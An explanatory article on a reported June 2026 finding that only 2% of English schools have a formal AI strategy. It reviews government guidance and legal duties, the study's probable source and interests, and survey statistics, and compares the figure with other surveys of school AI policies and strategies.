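# The June 2026 finding that only 2% of schools in England have an AI strategy

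## What an AI strategy is and what the government asks of schools

On 30 June 2026 the technology news site TechRadar reported a study that found that only 2% of schools in England had a formal artificial intelligence (AI) strategy. An AI strategy is an agreed plan that sets out what a school wants from AI, who is responsible for it, how staff will learn to use it and how leaders will check the results. Most such plans concern generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot that produces text, images or other material on request.

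A school can use AI software without a strategy, since a teacher with a free account can start without senior staff knowing. The 2% figure measures planning, and how bad it looks depends on whether schools have written their plans for AI under another name and on what the government has told them to write.

### How schools in England are run

England has roughly 24,000 schools, so 2% of them would be a little under 500. About nine in ten are state schools, which the government funds and which charge no fees. The rest are private (or independent) schools, which get most of their money from fees. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own school systems, and English guidance does not apply there.

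Around half of state schools are academies, which central government funds directly and charities called academy trusts run. Local councils oversee the rest. A multi-academy trust runs several schools, sometimes dozens, and can set one AI strategy for all of them. This complicates any count of schools with a strategy, because a headteacher may work under the trust's strategy without having written one, and two headteachers in the same trust could answer the same survey question differently.

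The Department for Education (DfE), the government department responsible for schools, publishes a lot of guidance, and its legal weight varies. Schools must have regard to statutory guidance, which in practice means following it unless they have a good reason not to. Other guidance is only advice, and schools can depart from it without breaking any rule. Ofsted inspects state schools and some private schools, and the Independent Schools Inspectorate inspects the other private schools.

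### Strategies, policies and habits

An AI policy is a set of rules on who may use which AI tools, and for what. For example, the leaders of an invented secondary school, Millbrook High, have agreed a two-page policy. Teachers may use Copilot through their school accounts to draft worksheets and letters, but they may not type in a pupil's name. Pupils may not use a chatbot for coursework.

Millbrook's leaders have never decided what AI is for, such as cutting the time teachers spend on planning or helping pupils who struggle with reading. No senior member of staff is responsible for AI. The only training was a talk one September, and a year later nobody knew whether the worksheets had got better or worse. The headteacher could truthfully report in one survey that the school has an AI policy and in another that it has no AI strategy.

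Millbrook may also have a digital strategy, which is a longer-term plan for all its technology, from the wireless network to the laptops, and may or may not cover AI. There is also informal practice, which is whatever staff and pupils do with AI on their own initiative, with or without any of these documents. Banning the tools does not necessarily end it. *AI in schools and trusts* (2026), a toolkit from the National Governance Association, the membership body for school governors and trustees, warns that where a school has not enabled AI, staff may be tempted to use personal accounts to get through their workload. The school then cannot see what they type in.

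People in schools do not separate these terms as neatly as the Millbrook example does. The National Governance Association, which prepared its toolkit with help from a Google employee, puts its advice on goals in a chapter about writing an AI policy. It advises boards and leaders to ask, before drafting any rules, which specific goals they want AI to support, how AI is already in use and what effect it is having. A document that answered those questions would be close to a strategy, whatever its title. The association also says the policy can stand alone, run across existing policies, or both. Survey answers about "strategies" and "policies" therefore depend a good deal on how each respondent understands the words.

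### The policy paper and the product standards

The government's main statement on the subject is a policy paper, the Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023). The department published it in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, and had updated it four times by August 2025. It covers the department's position on generative AI, focusing on the years of compulsory schooling.

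Law firms that advise schools have summarised the paper as a list of tasks. According to Forbes Solicitors' *Key takeaways on Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in Education*, schools should state what they intend to use AI for and make sure that the benefits outweigh the risks. They should also assess the risks, including those from unapproved uses, and keep to the age limits that AI companies set. A school that did all this would have written down a purpose for AI, which is the core of a strategy, but it might not call the result a strategy.

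Freeths, another law firm, points out in *DfE's updated AI and education policy* that the department's paper does not have the status of guidance and that schools remain free to make their own choices. The department also says schools can decide which uses of generative AI suit them, provided they meet their wider legal obligations.

In January 2025 the Department for Education added a second document, *Generative AI* (2025), originally subtitled "product safety expectations". On 19 January 2026 the department renamed the expectations "standards" and added four topics: cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. The official reason was to reflect changes to the Online Safety Act and emerging risks from generative AI, according to govdiff (2026), a website that logs changes to government pages.

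The current text of the Department for Education's *Generative AI* is mainly for companies that develop and sell educational software. A product for pupils should block harmful content throughout a conversation and alert staff when a pupil tries to reach it. By default it should start with hints and partial steps, and give a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers how often pupils try to get the software to do their thinking for them. Developers should avoid making a product seem like a person, for instance by having it write sentences that begin "I think".

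Schools can use the standards as a checklist when they choose a tool. This helps with purchasing, but Millbrook could use the checklist well without knowing what it wanted the tool to achieve.

### The leadership toolkit

The Department for Education (DfE) comes closest to telling schools how to plan in *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2025), a set of videos and worksheets for school leaders. The DfE published this toolkit in June 2025, alongside a longer course for teachers, and revised it in May 2026 as *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026). The revision has more on the danger that pupils will use AI to skip the effort through which they learn, and more examples from schools, but the advice on strategy is almost unchanged.

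Leaders begin with an audit. They note where the school stands on strategy, policies, staff training, the curriculum, pupils' use of AI and the buying of tools. Then they watch the videos and return to their answers to decide what to do next. The accompanying workbook, in a version from before the 2026 revision of the Department for Education's *The Safe and Effective Use of AI in Education*, has ten pages of audit questions, most of them with one column for the current position and another for actions. Some of the questions are about compliance:

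- Does the school have permission to put pupils' work into AI systems?
- Has it carried out a risk assessment on the AI products it already uses? (The workbook marks this as a key priority for any school that has not.)
- Do staff know which safeguarding procedures to follow if something goes wrong?

Others are closer to strategy. Leaders should say whether the school has clear roles and responsibilities for AI, what staff already know, and how each tool would improve learning. An early page has a space for the school's current AI vision statement, "if you have one".

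After the audit, the Department for Education asks leaders to define a clear purpose for AI and link it to the school development plan, which sets out the school's priorities for improvement. They should check that the school's systems can support AI safely, and invest in training. The department also suggests that they set up a steering group, appoint a team to guide and train colleagues, and monitor whether AI is working. Smaller schools might share a working group with neighbouring schools or their trust.

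The advice covers purpose, responsibility, training and checking, so a school that followed it in full would have everything that makes up an AI strategy, though it might have no document with that name. The department says that AI "should be considered as part of your school's wider digital strategy", and it treats even a separate AI policy as optional. A school "may decide" to write one or may add AI to its existing policies. Bukky Yusuf, deputy headteacher of Edith Kay School, goes further in one of the videos, arguing that AI planned as a standalone project would fail because it would sit outside the school's larger priorities.

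The department does not discourage separate strategies, however. The examples it added in 2026 include the Osborne Cooperative Academy Trust and Aylesbury High School. The trust's AI consultant, Jeff Howson, describes an AI strategy for everyone in the trust, including parents and governors. Olivia Raven, assistant headteacher at Aylesbury, says that a school would normally start with the strategy, but hers trained staff first because it expected pupils to begin using AI straight away. The school also blocked nearly all AI tools for a while. A survey during those months would have recorded the school as having no strategy, even though it had staff training and tight controls.

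### The digital strategy that AI is supposed to join

In its *Digital leadership and governance standards*, the Department for Education expects schools to take four steps in order, the last of which is to write a digital technology strategy that could cover AI. The school first gives a senior leader responsibility for digital technology, then brings its registers of contracts, equipment and data up to date, and then includes technology in its plans for disasters such as a cyber attack. The strategy must look at least two years ahead, support the school's development plan and take account of spending, risks and training needs. The senior leader should review it at least once a year.

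These steps make up one of six core standards that every school should be working towards by 2030, according to the Department for Education's *Meeting digital and technology standards in schools and colleges*. The other five cover broadband, wireless networks, network switches, cyber security, and the filtering and monitoring of internet use. The department repeated the 2030 target in July 2026 in *Plan technology for your school* (2026), which promoted an online service that helps schools measure themselves against the standards. The department also said there that more and more schools were benefiting from having a digital strategy.

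This means the 2% figure may understate how much schools plan for AI. Suppose Millbrook's leaders take the toolkit's advice and add three good pages on AI to their digital strategy, with goals, a named lead, a training calendar and a yearly review. If a survey then asks whether Millbrook has a formal AI strategy, they could reasonably answer "no". But having a digital strategy doesn't prove that a school has planned for AI. The leadership and governance standards do not mention AI, so a school could meet them in full with a plan for new laptops and better wifi, and it has until 2030 to do so. Counting the schools with digital strategies therefore wouldn't show how many have planned for AI.

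The first of the two deserves more weight when the survey question contains a word like "formal" or "standalone", because such a word makes a school like Millbrook more likely to answer no.

### What the law requires

Schools that use AI do have binding duties. Nearly all of them come from older law that applies to AI along with everything else.

Data protection is the most immediate requirement. Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation, a school needs one of six lawful grounds to process personal data such as pupils' names or marks. These grounds include consent, legal obligation and a task in the public interest. The law also requires a formal assessment of the risks to people's data when the processing is high-risk. The Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) and data protection in schools* adds that a school must explain in its privacy notice how generative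 AI tools collect, process and store data. In one of its examples, an administrator uses a free AI tool for help with an email to a parent about a child's behaviour. The administrator gives the tool notes that contain no personal data and adds the pupil's name and class to the email afterwards. If the administrator had entered the name into the tool, the school would first have needed to know what the tool did with it.

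Copyright law protects pupils' work as well. A teacher who uploads an essay to an AI system that trains on what users enter needs the pupil's permission and, if the pupil is under 18, a parent's or guardian's.

The main safeguarding document is *Keeping children safe in education*, statutory guidance that covers both private and state schools. Schools must have systems that block harmful online material and monitor for signs of danger. The Department for Education says schools should review these systems every year and include their use of generative AI in the review. Schools also need a child protection policy that covers online safety. Under equality law, state schools must also consider discrimination when they make decisions, which would include a decision to use software that might be biased against some pupils.

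None of this requires schools to have an AI strategy, so the 98% without a formal one are not breaking a rule. The department does not list a strategy among the things schools must have, either in the toolkit or in its guidance on data protection and digital leadership. In late 2025 an MP asked what guidance it had given headteachers and governors on AI. In the written answer *Schools* (2025), the education minister Olivia Bailey pointed to the policy paper and the online support materials, neither of which requires a strategy. Another law firm's summary, Geldards' *What schools and colleges need to know about generative AI*, likewise emphasises existing legal and safeguarding duties.

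Ofsted (2025) does not inspect AI as a separate subject or expect schools to use it in any particular way, or at all. It says it lacks the evidence to define good use. Inspectors can still consider how AI affects children, and they may ask leaders whether they thought about data protection, safeguarding and bias before introducing a tool. They may also look at a school's policy on pupils' use of AI for homework and coursework. Inspection therefore gives headteachers a fairly clear reason to write an AI policy, but much less reason to write a strategy.

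## The study behind the 2% figure

Neither the law nor school inspection gives headteachers much reason to write an AI strategy, so a low figure is unsurprising. How much more we can learn from the 2% figure depends on how many people answered the survey, who they were and how the question was worded. The public summary of the figure's most likely source leaves out most of these details.

### Where the figure comes from

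Hale (2026) reported the figure in *New study claims just 2% of schools in England have AI strategies*, published in TechRadar's section for business readers. The summary line narrows the headline's "AI strategies" to "formal AI strategies", which may exclude plans that are part of a digital strategy.

The summary line also links the lack of formal strategies to most schools' struggle to expand their use of AI safely. Counting strategies can't establish that link, because researchers would have to compare schools that have a strategy with schools that don't. A survey that finds strategies in only 2% of schools has very few schools in the first group.

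The study is probably *AI in schools*, a joint report by the education charity Teach First and the consulting firm Accenture on how school leaders in England (headteachers, other members of a school's senior team, and executives of academy trusts) think about and use AI. Its subject fits, as does its argument that AI is already in schools and leaders have yet to manage it deliberately. The timing is also plausible, because Teach First lists the report first, above a document from February 2026, in a list of publications that runs roughly from newest to oldest. But the link is unconfirmed, because the charity's summary of the report contains neither the 2% figure nor the phrase about AI being "already embedded" that Hale's headline quotes.

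If the 2% came from another study, the gaps in the joint report's summary would be irrelevant, but the arithmetic of small percentages would still apply.

### What the publishers stand to gain

Teach First is a charity that recruits graduates and trains them as teachers, mainly for schools in poorer areas. It also runs courses for school leaders. *Outsourcing firm misses out as Teach First keeps contract* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reported in the newspaper Schools Week that the charity had beaten the outsourcing company Serco to keep an £89 million government contract to recruit high-achieving graduates. The training scheme has shared the charity's name for 23 years but will soon be renamed, according to *'New chapter' for Teach First as training scheme renamed* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026).

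Teach First is a charity that trains leaders, so it benefits when a survey finds that leaders need training. It also campaigns on educational disadvantage, and several of its other recent reports are about poverty and the gap in results between richer and poorer pupils. It would probably have looked at AI from that angle whatever the survey found.

Accenture sells advice on AI to companies and governments, including advice on how to reorganise work around it. Its *Widespread AI Adoption in the UK Has Yet to Scale* (2026), published two months before the TechRadar article, reported that only one in ten UK organisations had scaled AI successfully or embedded it in their core operations. It also said that workers were taking up AI faster than their organisations were changing, and that the gap was widening. The joint report makes much the same argument about teachers and schools.

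The firm also has a charitable programme. In June, Accenture (2026) announced that projects it supports had reached more than a million people in the UK with devices, internet connections and training in digital and AI skills. Many came from groups that have historically had less access to technology.

Interests of this kind are more likely to affect which question a survey asks and which result goes in the press release, and they give no reason to think that anyone made up or distorted the answers. Reporting that 2% of schools have a formal strategy makes a stronger case for help with planning than reporting how many have started work on one, and the two figures can be very far apart. Tes reported that when the law firm Browne Jacobson polled school leaders in early 2025, 9% had an agreed AI strategy and nearly a third had one in development. If the poll had offered only "yes" and "no",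 that third would have had to choose, and the share answering "yes" could have been anywhere from 9% to about 40%.

### How Teach First and Accenture gathered their evidence

Teach First and Accenture combined a survey of school leaders in England with interviews. They used the survey to find trends across schools, and the interviews to learn in more detail what leaders think, what they do and how they make decisions from day to day. Their summary does not give the number of people who took part in either, the dates, the name of any polling company, the wording of the questions or the method of weighting. (Weighting means adjusting the answers so that the respondents match the make-up of the whole group.)

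For comparison, the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, published these details for its survey on AI in schools in *Artificial advantage* (2025). It used Teacher Tapp, a polling service that puts short daily questions to a panel of teachers in England. More than 10,000 teachers answered between 3 and 14 April 2025, including over 600 headteachers and over 2,000 other senior leaders. The Sutton Trust weighted the results by how schools are funded and the age group they teach, and by teachers' age, gender and seniority. Readers can use these details to estimate how far off its percentages might be.

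These details can change the meaning of a figure like 2%, and the most basic is whether it is a share of schools or of leaders. In an invented survey of 100 people, 98 are headteachers of single schools and two are trust executives who each run 30 schools. If only the executives report a strategy, then 2% of respondents have one, but their strategies cover 60 of the 158 schools, or 38%. If only two of the headteachers report one instead, the share of schools is 1.3%, yet either result could be reported as "2% of schools have an AI strategy".

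Weighting can also change the figure. Suppose 500 leaders answer, half from primary schools and half from secondaries, although secondaries make up only a fifth of the schools the survey is supposed to represent. If eight secondary leaders (3.2%) and two primary leaders (0.8%) have a strategy, the raw result is 10 in 500, or 2%. Weighting lowers it to 1.3%, because primary schools then count for four-fifths of the total.

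The figure also depends on how the researchers found their respondents. Leaders who care about AI are more likely to finish a questionnaire about it and probably more likely to have a plan, which would make the figure too high. A sample from schools that already work with Teach First might make it too low, since those schools tend to be in poorer areas and have less time for planning. Either effect could easily be larger than the figure itself.

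### How far chance could move the figure

Even random samples give slightly different answers each time. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true figure in about 95 of every 100 such surveys.

The textbook formula works badly for small percentages. If 2 leaders in 100 report a strategy, it gives 2% plus or minus 2.7 points, and so a range that starts below zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids this:

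$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of respondents who said yes, $n$ is the number of respondents, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If 2 of 100 respondents said yes, the interval is 3.8% ± 3.2 percentage points, or about 0.6% to 7.0%.

Without the study's sample size, we can only work through plausible ones. The last column of this table applies each range to the roughly 24,000 schools in England, assuming that each respondent represents one school.

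| Leaders surveyed | Leaders with a strategy | 95% interval | Number of schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.6% to 7.0% | 130 to 1,700 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.8% to 5.0% | 190 to 1,200 |
| 500 | 10 | 1.1% to 3.6% | 260 to 870 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.3% to 3.1% | 310 to 740 |

Because of rounding alone, the true figure behind 2%, or about 480 schools, could be anywhere from 1.5% up to 2.5%, or 360 to 600 schools.

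Weighting widens the intervals because some answers count for more than others. In the invented survey of primary and secondary leaders, the 500 weighted answers give about as much information as 368 unweighted ones.

I would not rely on the exact number, but chance does not explain the broad result. Even at the top of the widest range in the table, 93% of schools would have no formal strategy. Chance is also unlikely to explain the whole gap between the 2% figure and the higher ones in other surveys, such as the Sutton Trust's 9% of state schools and 27% of private schools. Differences in wording and in who answered probably explain more of the gap than chance does.

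Wrong answers are a bigger worry than chance when so few leaders report having a strategy. If 1% of the leaders without one ticked "yes" anyway, because they were thinking of their AI policy or felt that they ought to have a plan, that would be about five people in a survey of 500, or half of the ten who make up the 2%. Mistakes in the other direction could matter even more, because nearly everyone answered "no". If 3% of those leaders had a real plan for AI inside a digital strategy, the true share with a plan would be about 5%, more than double the published figure.

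### Leaders who use AI themselves

The main finding of the joint report by Teach First and Accenture is that schools are "much more likely to create clear plans" when their leaders use and explore AI themselves. Staff in these schools also tend to feel more confident, and the culture makes people comfortable with trying new things. The summary gives no percentages for these findings.

One explanation is that using AI leads to planning. A headteacher who has drafted letters with Copilot has seen it save time and invent facts. She knows roughly what to allow and what to warn people about, and she can answer a nervous colleague's questions. Without that experience, she might put off the decision or copy another school's policy.

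Leaders may also use AI because their school has a plan for it. The plan may provide them with paid accounts and training, and may require them to set an example. The initiative can also come from staff. In Ofsted's interviews for *Insights from early adopters of artificial intelligence in schools*, AI enthusiasts, most of them teachers, had often persuaded senior leaders to adopt it.

A third possibility is that something else produces both. A large school with spare money, a good technology team and a deputy head with a free afternoon each week will probably have leaders who try out AI and leaders who write plans, even if neither activity affects the other. Curiosity could also lead to both. Aylesbury High School, which trained its staff before it had a strategy, shows how this might happen. In the Department for Education's *Leadership transcript*, the school's assistant headteacher says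 she began by searching the internet for advice to schools, found very little and ended up reading guidance from a government department in Germany. Someone that interested would probably have tried the tools and made a plan, whichever came first.

If the same person reports both how much they use AI and how clear the school's plans are, an enthusiast may also rate both too generously. A teacher at the same school might see no clear plan. The interviews could have revealed some of this, but only if they included staff who were not leaders, and the summary mentions only leaders.

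It is also unclear what Teach First and Accenture counted as a "clear plan". If they meant a formal strategy, and if the 2% is theirs, the finding would be based on only a handful of schools. Suppose that 300 of 500 leaders use AI themselves, and that eight of the ten schools with a strategy are led by one of these 300. Leaders who use AI would then be more than two and a half times as likely to have a strategy. But even if leaders' own use made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would appear by chance about one time in six. The researchers more likely counted something looser and more common, such as an agreed but unwritten approach. The finding would then be more reliable, but far more than 2% of schools would have some sort of plan.

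A trial could settle the direction of cause. Researchers would give leaders at randomly chosen schools time and training to use AI, then compare those schools' plans a year later with the plans of schools still waiting for the same support. If they counted only formal strategies, they would need more than 1,000 schools in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. They would need far fewer schools if they scored each school's plans on a scale.

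I suspect that leaders' use of AI does help somewhat, because it is hard to plan well for a tool you have never used. But "much more likely" describes a correlation, and using a chatbot may not by itself lead a headteacher to develop a plan.

### Time, money and schools in poorer areas

Teach First and Accenture argue that uneven confidence, skill and capacity among staff, rather than the technology, could hold AI back in schools. They add that schools in more deprived communities often have less time, less money and fewer senior staff to spare, which makes it harder to experiment or train staff. Their pupils may also lack devices, digital skills or confidence with technology. The two organisations warn that existing inequalities could grow if schools adopt AI piecemeal.

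This is slightly at odds with the claim that technology is not the obstacle, since a pupil with no laptop at home does have a technology problem. Both can be true if schools mostly have the equipment they need but some families do not. A school would deal with the two problems differently, because training teachers does not help a pupil without a laptop, and setting homework that requires AI would make that pupil's position worse.

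The warning depends on three assumptions. The first is that poorer schools have less capacity to plan, which is very plausible, and the Sutton Trust found that training on AI was less common in schools with poorer intakes. The second is that weaker planning leads schools to use AI worse, or to use it less. The third is that this affects what pupils learn. This is the least certain, because it depends on how much AI helps when schools use it well and how much it harms when they don't. For example, schools that were too busy to adopt a tool will have lost nothing if it turns out to be useless.

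The 2% figure does little to support the warning. If only 2% of schools have a formal strategy, almost all schools lack one, rich and poor alike. Even if all of the schools with a strategy were in the better-off half, only 4% of that half would have one, compared with none of the other half. Any serious inequality between schools today must come from differences in training, equipment and everyday practice, which a count of strategies does not measure.

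### The five recommendations

The joint report ends with advice for school leaders. In brief, Teach First and Accenture recommend that they:

1. use AI themselves, where staff can see them do it;
2. be clear about what they want AI to achieve and where its use should stay limited;
3. begin with practical, low-risk tasks such as lesson planning and administration;
4. make it safe for staff to try things out and improve on them;
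5. give staff regular chances to learn from one another.

This advice is sensible and cheap to follow. None of it requires a school to hire a consultant or buy a course, which makes it less likely that the publishers wrote the report to sell something.

The evidence for the report's recommendations is weaker than the wording suggests. The summary presents most of them as descriptions of successful schools, for example that the schools making the most progress are typically those whose leaders visibly use AI. The report was meant to highlight what the most effective teams do, but researchers who look mainly at successful schools can't tell whether struggling schools do the same things. Nearly every school may start with lesson planning, for example, because it is the obvious place to start. The summary also doesn't explain how the researchers decided which teams were effective. "Progress"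 might mean that pupils learn more, that teachers get home earlier, or only that more staff use AI.

The third recommendation needs care in practice. Lesson planning poses little risk to pupils' privacy, since a worksheet on volcanoes contains no personal data, but a confidently stated error in the worksheet still reaches thirty children. Administration is riskier because much of it involves pupils' names, marks and behaviour, so a school would have to decide which administrative tasks it meant before telling staff to start with them.

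More surprisingly, none of the five recommendations, as the summary gives them, is to write a formal strategy, even though the report may be the source of the 2% figure. The closest is the second, which is that leaders should decide what AI is for. The list doesn't include putting anyone in charge of AI or checking whether it is working, both of which the Department for Education asks for in its toolkit.

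Millbrook High, the invented school with a two-page policy and no strategy, could follow all five by the end of next term. The headteacher would draft her newsletter with Copilot and mention it in the staff meeting. She would tell staff to use AI to cut planning time but not for marking. Teachers would start with worksheets, report their failures openly and swap tips on the first Monday of each month. The school would be much better prepared than it is now, but it would still have to answer no if a survey asked whether it had a formal AI strategy.

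## Other surveys of how many schools have a strategy or policy

Hale's figure of 2% is the lowest of several estimates. Between April 2024 and February 2026, five other organisations surveyed teachers or school leaders in England about AI strategies, AI rules or digital strategies, and their results range from 9% to just over half. Most of these figures could be true together, because the organisations asked different people about different documents.

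### Schools with an AI strategy

In the Sutton Trust's April 2025 poll, the largest survey to use the word "strategy", more than 10,000 teachers said whether their school had a clear school-wide staff strategy on using AI. In state schools, 9% said yes and 90% said no, compared with 27% and 71% in private schools. Overall, 88% said no, which implies about 11% said yes.

Private schools generally have more money per pupil, and they have to attract parents who may ask about AI when they visit. Both are plausible reasons to plan early, though the poll did not test them. Pupils' ages could also explain part of the gap. Secondary schools plan for technology more often than primaries do, so the private figure would be higher if more of the private school teachers in the sample taught older children, but hardly enough to triple it.

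Among state schools, the Sutton Trust found a similar gap by inspection grade. In schools that Ofsted had rated Outstanding, 18% of teachers said their school had a clear AI strategy, compared with 8% in schools rated Good and 6% in schools with either of the two lower grades. Ofsted stopped giving state schools a single overall grade in September 2024, so these grades were at least seven months old and some were much older. A school's AI strategy is therefore unlikely to be the reason for its grade. It is more likely that schools that were already well run, or had fewer urgent problems, got round to AI sooner.

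Many more schools had someone responsible for AI than had a strategy. The Sutton Trust also asked teachers whether anyone had clear responsibility for monitoring their school's use of AI, and 55% said nobody did (57% in state schools and 42% in private ones). Up to 45% therefore knew of a responsible person, about four times the share who knew of a strategy. This person was usually a member of the senior team who had other duties. The answers differed only slightly by pupils' family income. In the quarter of state schools with the most pupils eligible for free school meals, 58% of teachers said nobody was responsible, compared with 52% in the quarter with the fewest.

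About 400 of the teachers worked in schools that expected them to use AI. Even among these teachers, 65% said their school had no strategy and 37% said nobody was monitoring AI use. Evidently, some heads tell staff to use AI without first agreeing a plan for it, or without telling staff what the plan is.

The other figure for strategies is 9%, from Browne Jacobson's poll of more than 200 chief executives, executive headteachers, trustees and governors, as reported in Tes' *Schools lack expertise in AI, leaders warn* (2025). Tes published the results on 19 February 2025, so the leaders answered at least about two months before the Sutton Trust's teachers did.

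These leaders represented around 1,650 schools, or roughly eight each, so they were not typical headteachers, and many must have worked for multi-academy trusts. While 9% had agreed a strategy, 54% believed that their organisation was ready to implement AI effectively, so many did not seem to think that a school needs a strategy before it can use AI well. Three-quarters did not agree that their organisation had enough expertise in AI, and some of the leaders who felt ready must have been among them.

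### Schools with an AI policy

Rules about AI are much more common than strategies. The National Education Union (NEU), which represents teachers and support staff, surveyed its members between 5 and 16 February 2026. In the NEU's *State of education*, 49% of teachers in English state schools said their school had no AI policy for staff or pupils, 31% said it had policies for both, and the remaining fifth said it had a policy for only one group. The union gives the number of teachers as 9,408 in one place and 10,311 in another, but either is large enough to make the percentages precise.

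The NEU also reports that 66% of teachers had no policy for pupils. Together these figures imply that about 17% worked in schools with rules for staff only and about 3% in schools with rules for pupils only. It is a little surprising that rules for pupils are less common, since cheating is one of teachers' main worries about AI. Schools may think their existing plagiarism rules already cover pupils. The figure for pupils was also 66% in 2025, although many more teachers were using AI themselves by 2026.

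*Secondary school teachers and AI* (2024), from BCS, the professional body for information technology, reports a Teacher Tapp survey of 5,298 secondary school teachers in about 2,600 schools, carried out between April and June 2024. It found that 41% worked in schools with no agreed approach to AI and 17% didn't know what their school had agreed, if anything, which leaves 42% who knew of some approach.

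That seems high for so early a date, but an "agreed approach" need not be written down and could be a ban. BCS found that only 5% of schools allowed pupils to use AI in their work and 6% taught them how to use it. The National Literacy Trust asked about documents in a survey the same year, cited by the Sutton Trust, and got a much lower figure, with only one in ten teachers saying their school had an AI use policy.

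### Digital strategies that cover AI

A count of AI strategies can miss plans that are part of a digital strategy. The Department for Education's *Technology in schools survey report*, published on 27 November 2025, gives some idea of how many schools have a digital strategy.

According to the *Technology in schools survey 2024 to 2025 research report*, 55% of mainstream state schools in England had a digital technology strategy and another 22% were developing one. Secondary schools were more likely than primaries to have a strategy (70% against 52%). IFF Research surveyed 795 leaders of these schools between January and May 2025 and weighted their answers to match all mainstream state primary and secondary schools in England.

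Leaders who had a digital strategy or were developing one said what it covered or would cover. Of six topics, the most common was a plan for maintaining equipment, at 76%, and the least common was "An approach to using Gen AI safely & appropriately", at 45%. These leaders represented 77% of schools, so about 35% of all state schools had or were developing a digital strategy that included generative AI.

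A third of schools is far more than 2%, but this count includes unfinished strategies, and a single paragraph on safe use would qualify. Such a paragraph might be closer to a policy than to a plan for what the school wants from AI. Only 22% of leaders had a formal plan for evaluating whether the technology they used was effective, and another 13% monitored it less formally.

IFF Research also interviewed some leaders and IT staff whose schools had no digital strategy. They most often blamed cost, because they saw little point in planning for equipment the school couldn't afford. Some had left the decision to their trust. Others felt technology was changing so quickly that any plan would soon be out of date. This objection is probably stronger for AI than for laptops.

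### Why the results run from 2% to about half

| Source | When people answered | Who answered | What they were asked about | Share with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCS | April to June 2024 | Secondary teachers | An agreed approach to AI | 42% |
| Browne Jacobson, in Tes | By February 2025 | Leaders, many from trusts | An agreed AI strategy | 9% |
| *Technology in schools survey* | January to May 2025 | Leaders of state schools | A digital strategy | 55% |
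| Sutton Trust | April 2025 | Teachers | A clear school-wide AI strategy | 9% state, 27% private |
| NEU | February 2026 | Teachers in state schools | Any AI policy | 51% |
| Hale | Reported in June 2026 | Probably leaders | A formal AI strategy | 2% |

The results differ mostly because the surveys ask about different types of document. About half of teachers or leaders report an AI policy or a digital strategy, while about a tenth report an AI strategy. Millbrook High, the invented school with a two-page policy, would be among the 31% in the NEU's survey with rules for both staff and pupils, but it would count as a "no" in three of the other rows.

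This doesn't explain why 2% is so much lower than 9%, since both figures are about AI strategies. The 2% figure is more recent, so it ought to be higher, because schools have had more time to plan. It also probably came from leaders, which should have raised it too, because leaders tend to report more planning than teachers do. In the BCS survey, 33% of headteachers said their school had no approach to AI, compared with 41% of all the teachers. In the department's survey, 70% of secondary leaders said their school had a digital strategy, but only 40% of secondary teachers agreed that their school or trust clearly communicated one.

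Leaders and teachers can disagree about whether their school has an AI plan without either being wrong. If a headteacher has agreed a plan with the governors but the maths teachers have never seen it, the headteacher can correctly say the school has one, even though it has not changed what those teachers do. The headteacher's answer is more useful for counting how many schools have a document, but the teachers' answer is often more useful for judging whether schools are managing AI.

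The most likely reason for the low figure is therefore the word "formal" or an unusual sample. The department's survey shows that a stricter definition can lower the figure considerably. In that survey, 77% of schools had a digital strategy or were developing one, and 55% had one in place. Only about 26% had a strategy in a separate document, because the rest of those with one in place had included it in something broader, such as a school improvement plan. If 45% of the separate documents covered generative AI, as in the wider group, then about 12% of schools had a separate digital strategy that covered it. A formal strategy only about AI would be rarer still, so 2% begins to look possible.

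The share of primary schools with any digital strategy barely changed between 2023 and 2025. The share with a separate digital strategy rose from 17% to 25%, while the share that covered it in a wider school strategy fell from 37% to 27%. Counting only separate documents would therefore have given a false impression of rapid progress.

The word "clear" in the Sutton Trust's question calls for a judgement of quality, so a teacher who has read the school's strategy and found it vague might reasonably answer no. American figures suggest that the effect could be large. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, half of middle and high schools in the United States have AI policies, but just 6% of teachers say those policies are clear. The Sutton Trust's 9% may therefore leave out some schools that have a strategy, which makes the 2% even harder to explain by wording alone.

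Private schools make up about a tenth of schools in England. If 27% of them had a strategy, they alone would account for 2.7% of all schools, more than the 2% the study found. So either the study left out private schools, or it counted something much narrower than the strategies private school teachers had in mind.

#### Shares of teachers and shares of schools

The NEU says half of schools have no policy, but its 49% figure is a share of teachers. A secondary school with 80 teachers is much more likely to appear in a survey of teachers than a village primary with six, so large schools influence the result more.

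In the department's figures, 52% of primaries and 70% of secondaries have a digital strategy. The figure for all schools is 55%, because primaries are far more numerous. But primaries and secondaries employ roughly equal numbers of teachers, so about 61% of teachers work in a school with a digital strategy. Counting teachers instead of schools probably makes less difference to the NEU's result, because the union found that secondaries were only slightly more likely than primaries to have an AI policy.

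The effect can be much larger when each respondent runs several schools. If Browne Jacobson polled exactly 200 leaders, 18 of them had an agreed strategy. If those 18 ran one school each, their strategies would cover about 1% of the 1,650 schools in the survey. If they each ran a trust of 20 schools, their strategies would cover about 22%. The survey's 9% of leaders could therefore represent a smaller share of schools than the 2% in the June 2026 finding, or a much larger one.

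#### Agreed plans and plans in development

In Browne Jacobson's survey of 200 leaders, the share with an agreed strategy would rise from 9% to about 40% if it included those still developing one. The 9% is 18 leaders, and "nearly a third" were developing a strategy, which would add 62 if the exact share was 31%.

The larger figure would be more useful if most of the 62 were about to finish. If even a third of them had finished by June 2026, almost 20% would have had an agreed strategy, and a result of 2% that month would be very odd.

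Plans in development do not always get finished, though. In the department's 2023 survey, 21% of primary schools and 19% of secondaries had a digital strategy in progress. Two years later, the figures were 22% and 20%, and the share of schools with a finished strategy was much the same, although some schools must have completed theirs while others let an old one lapse. "In development" can cover anything from a final draft to an item that the senior team keeps postponing, so 40% is best read as an upper limit on Browne Jacobson's figure.

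### Differences that chance cannot explain

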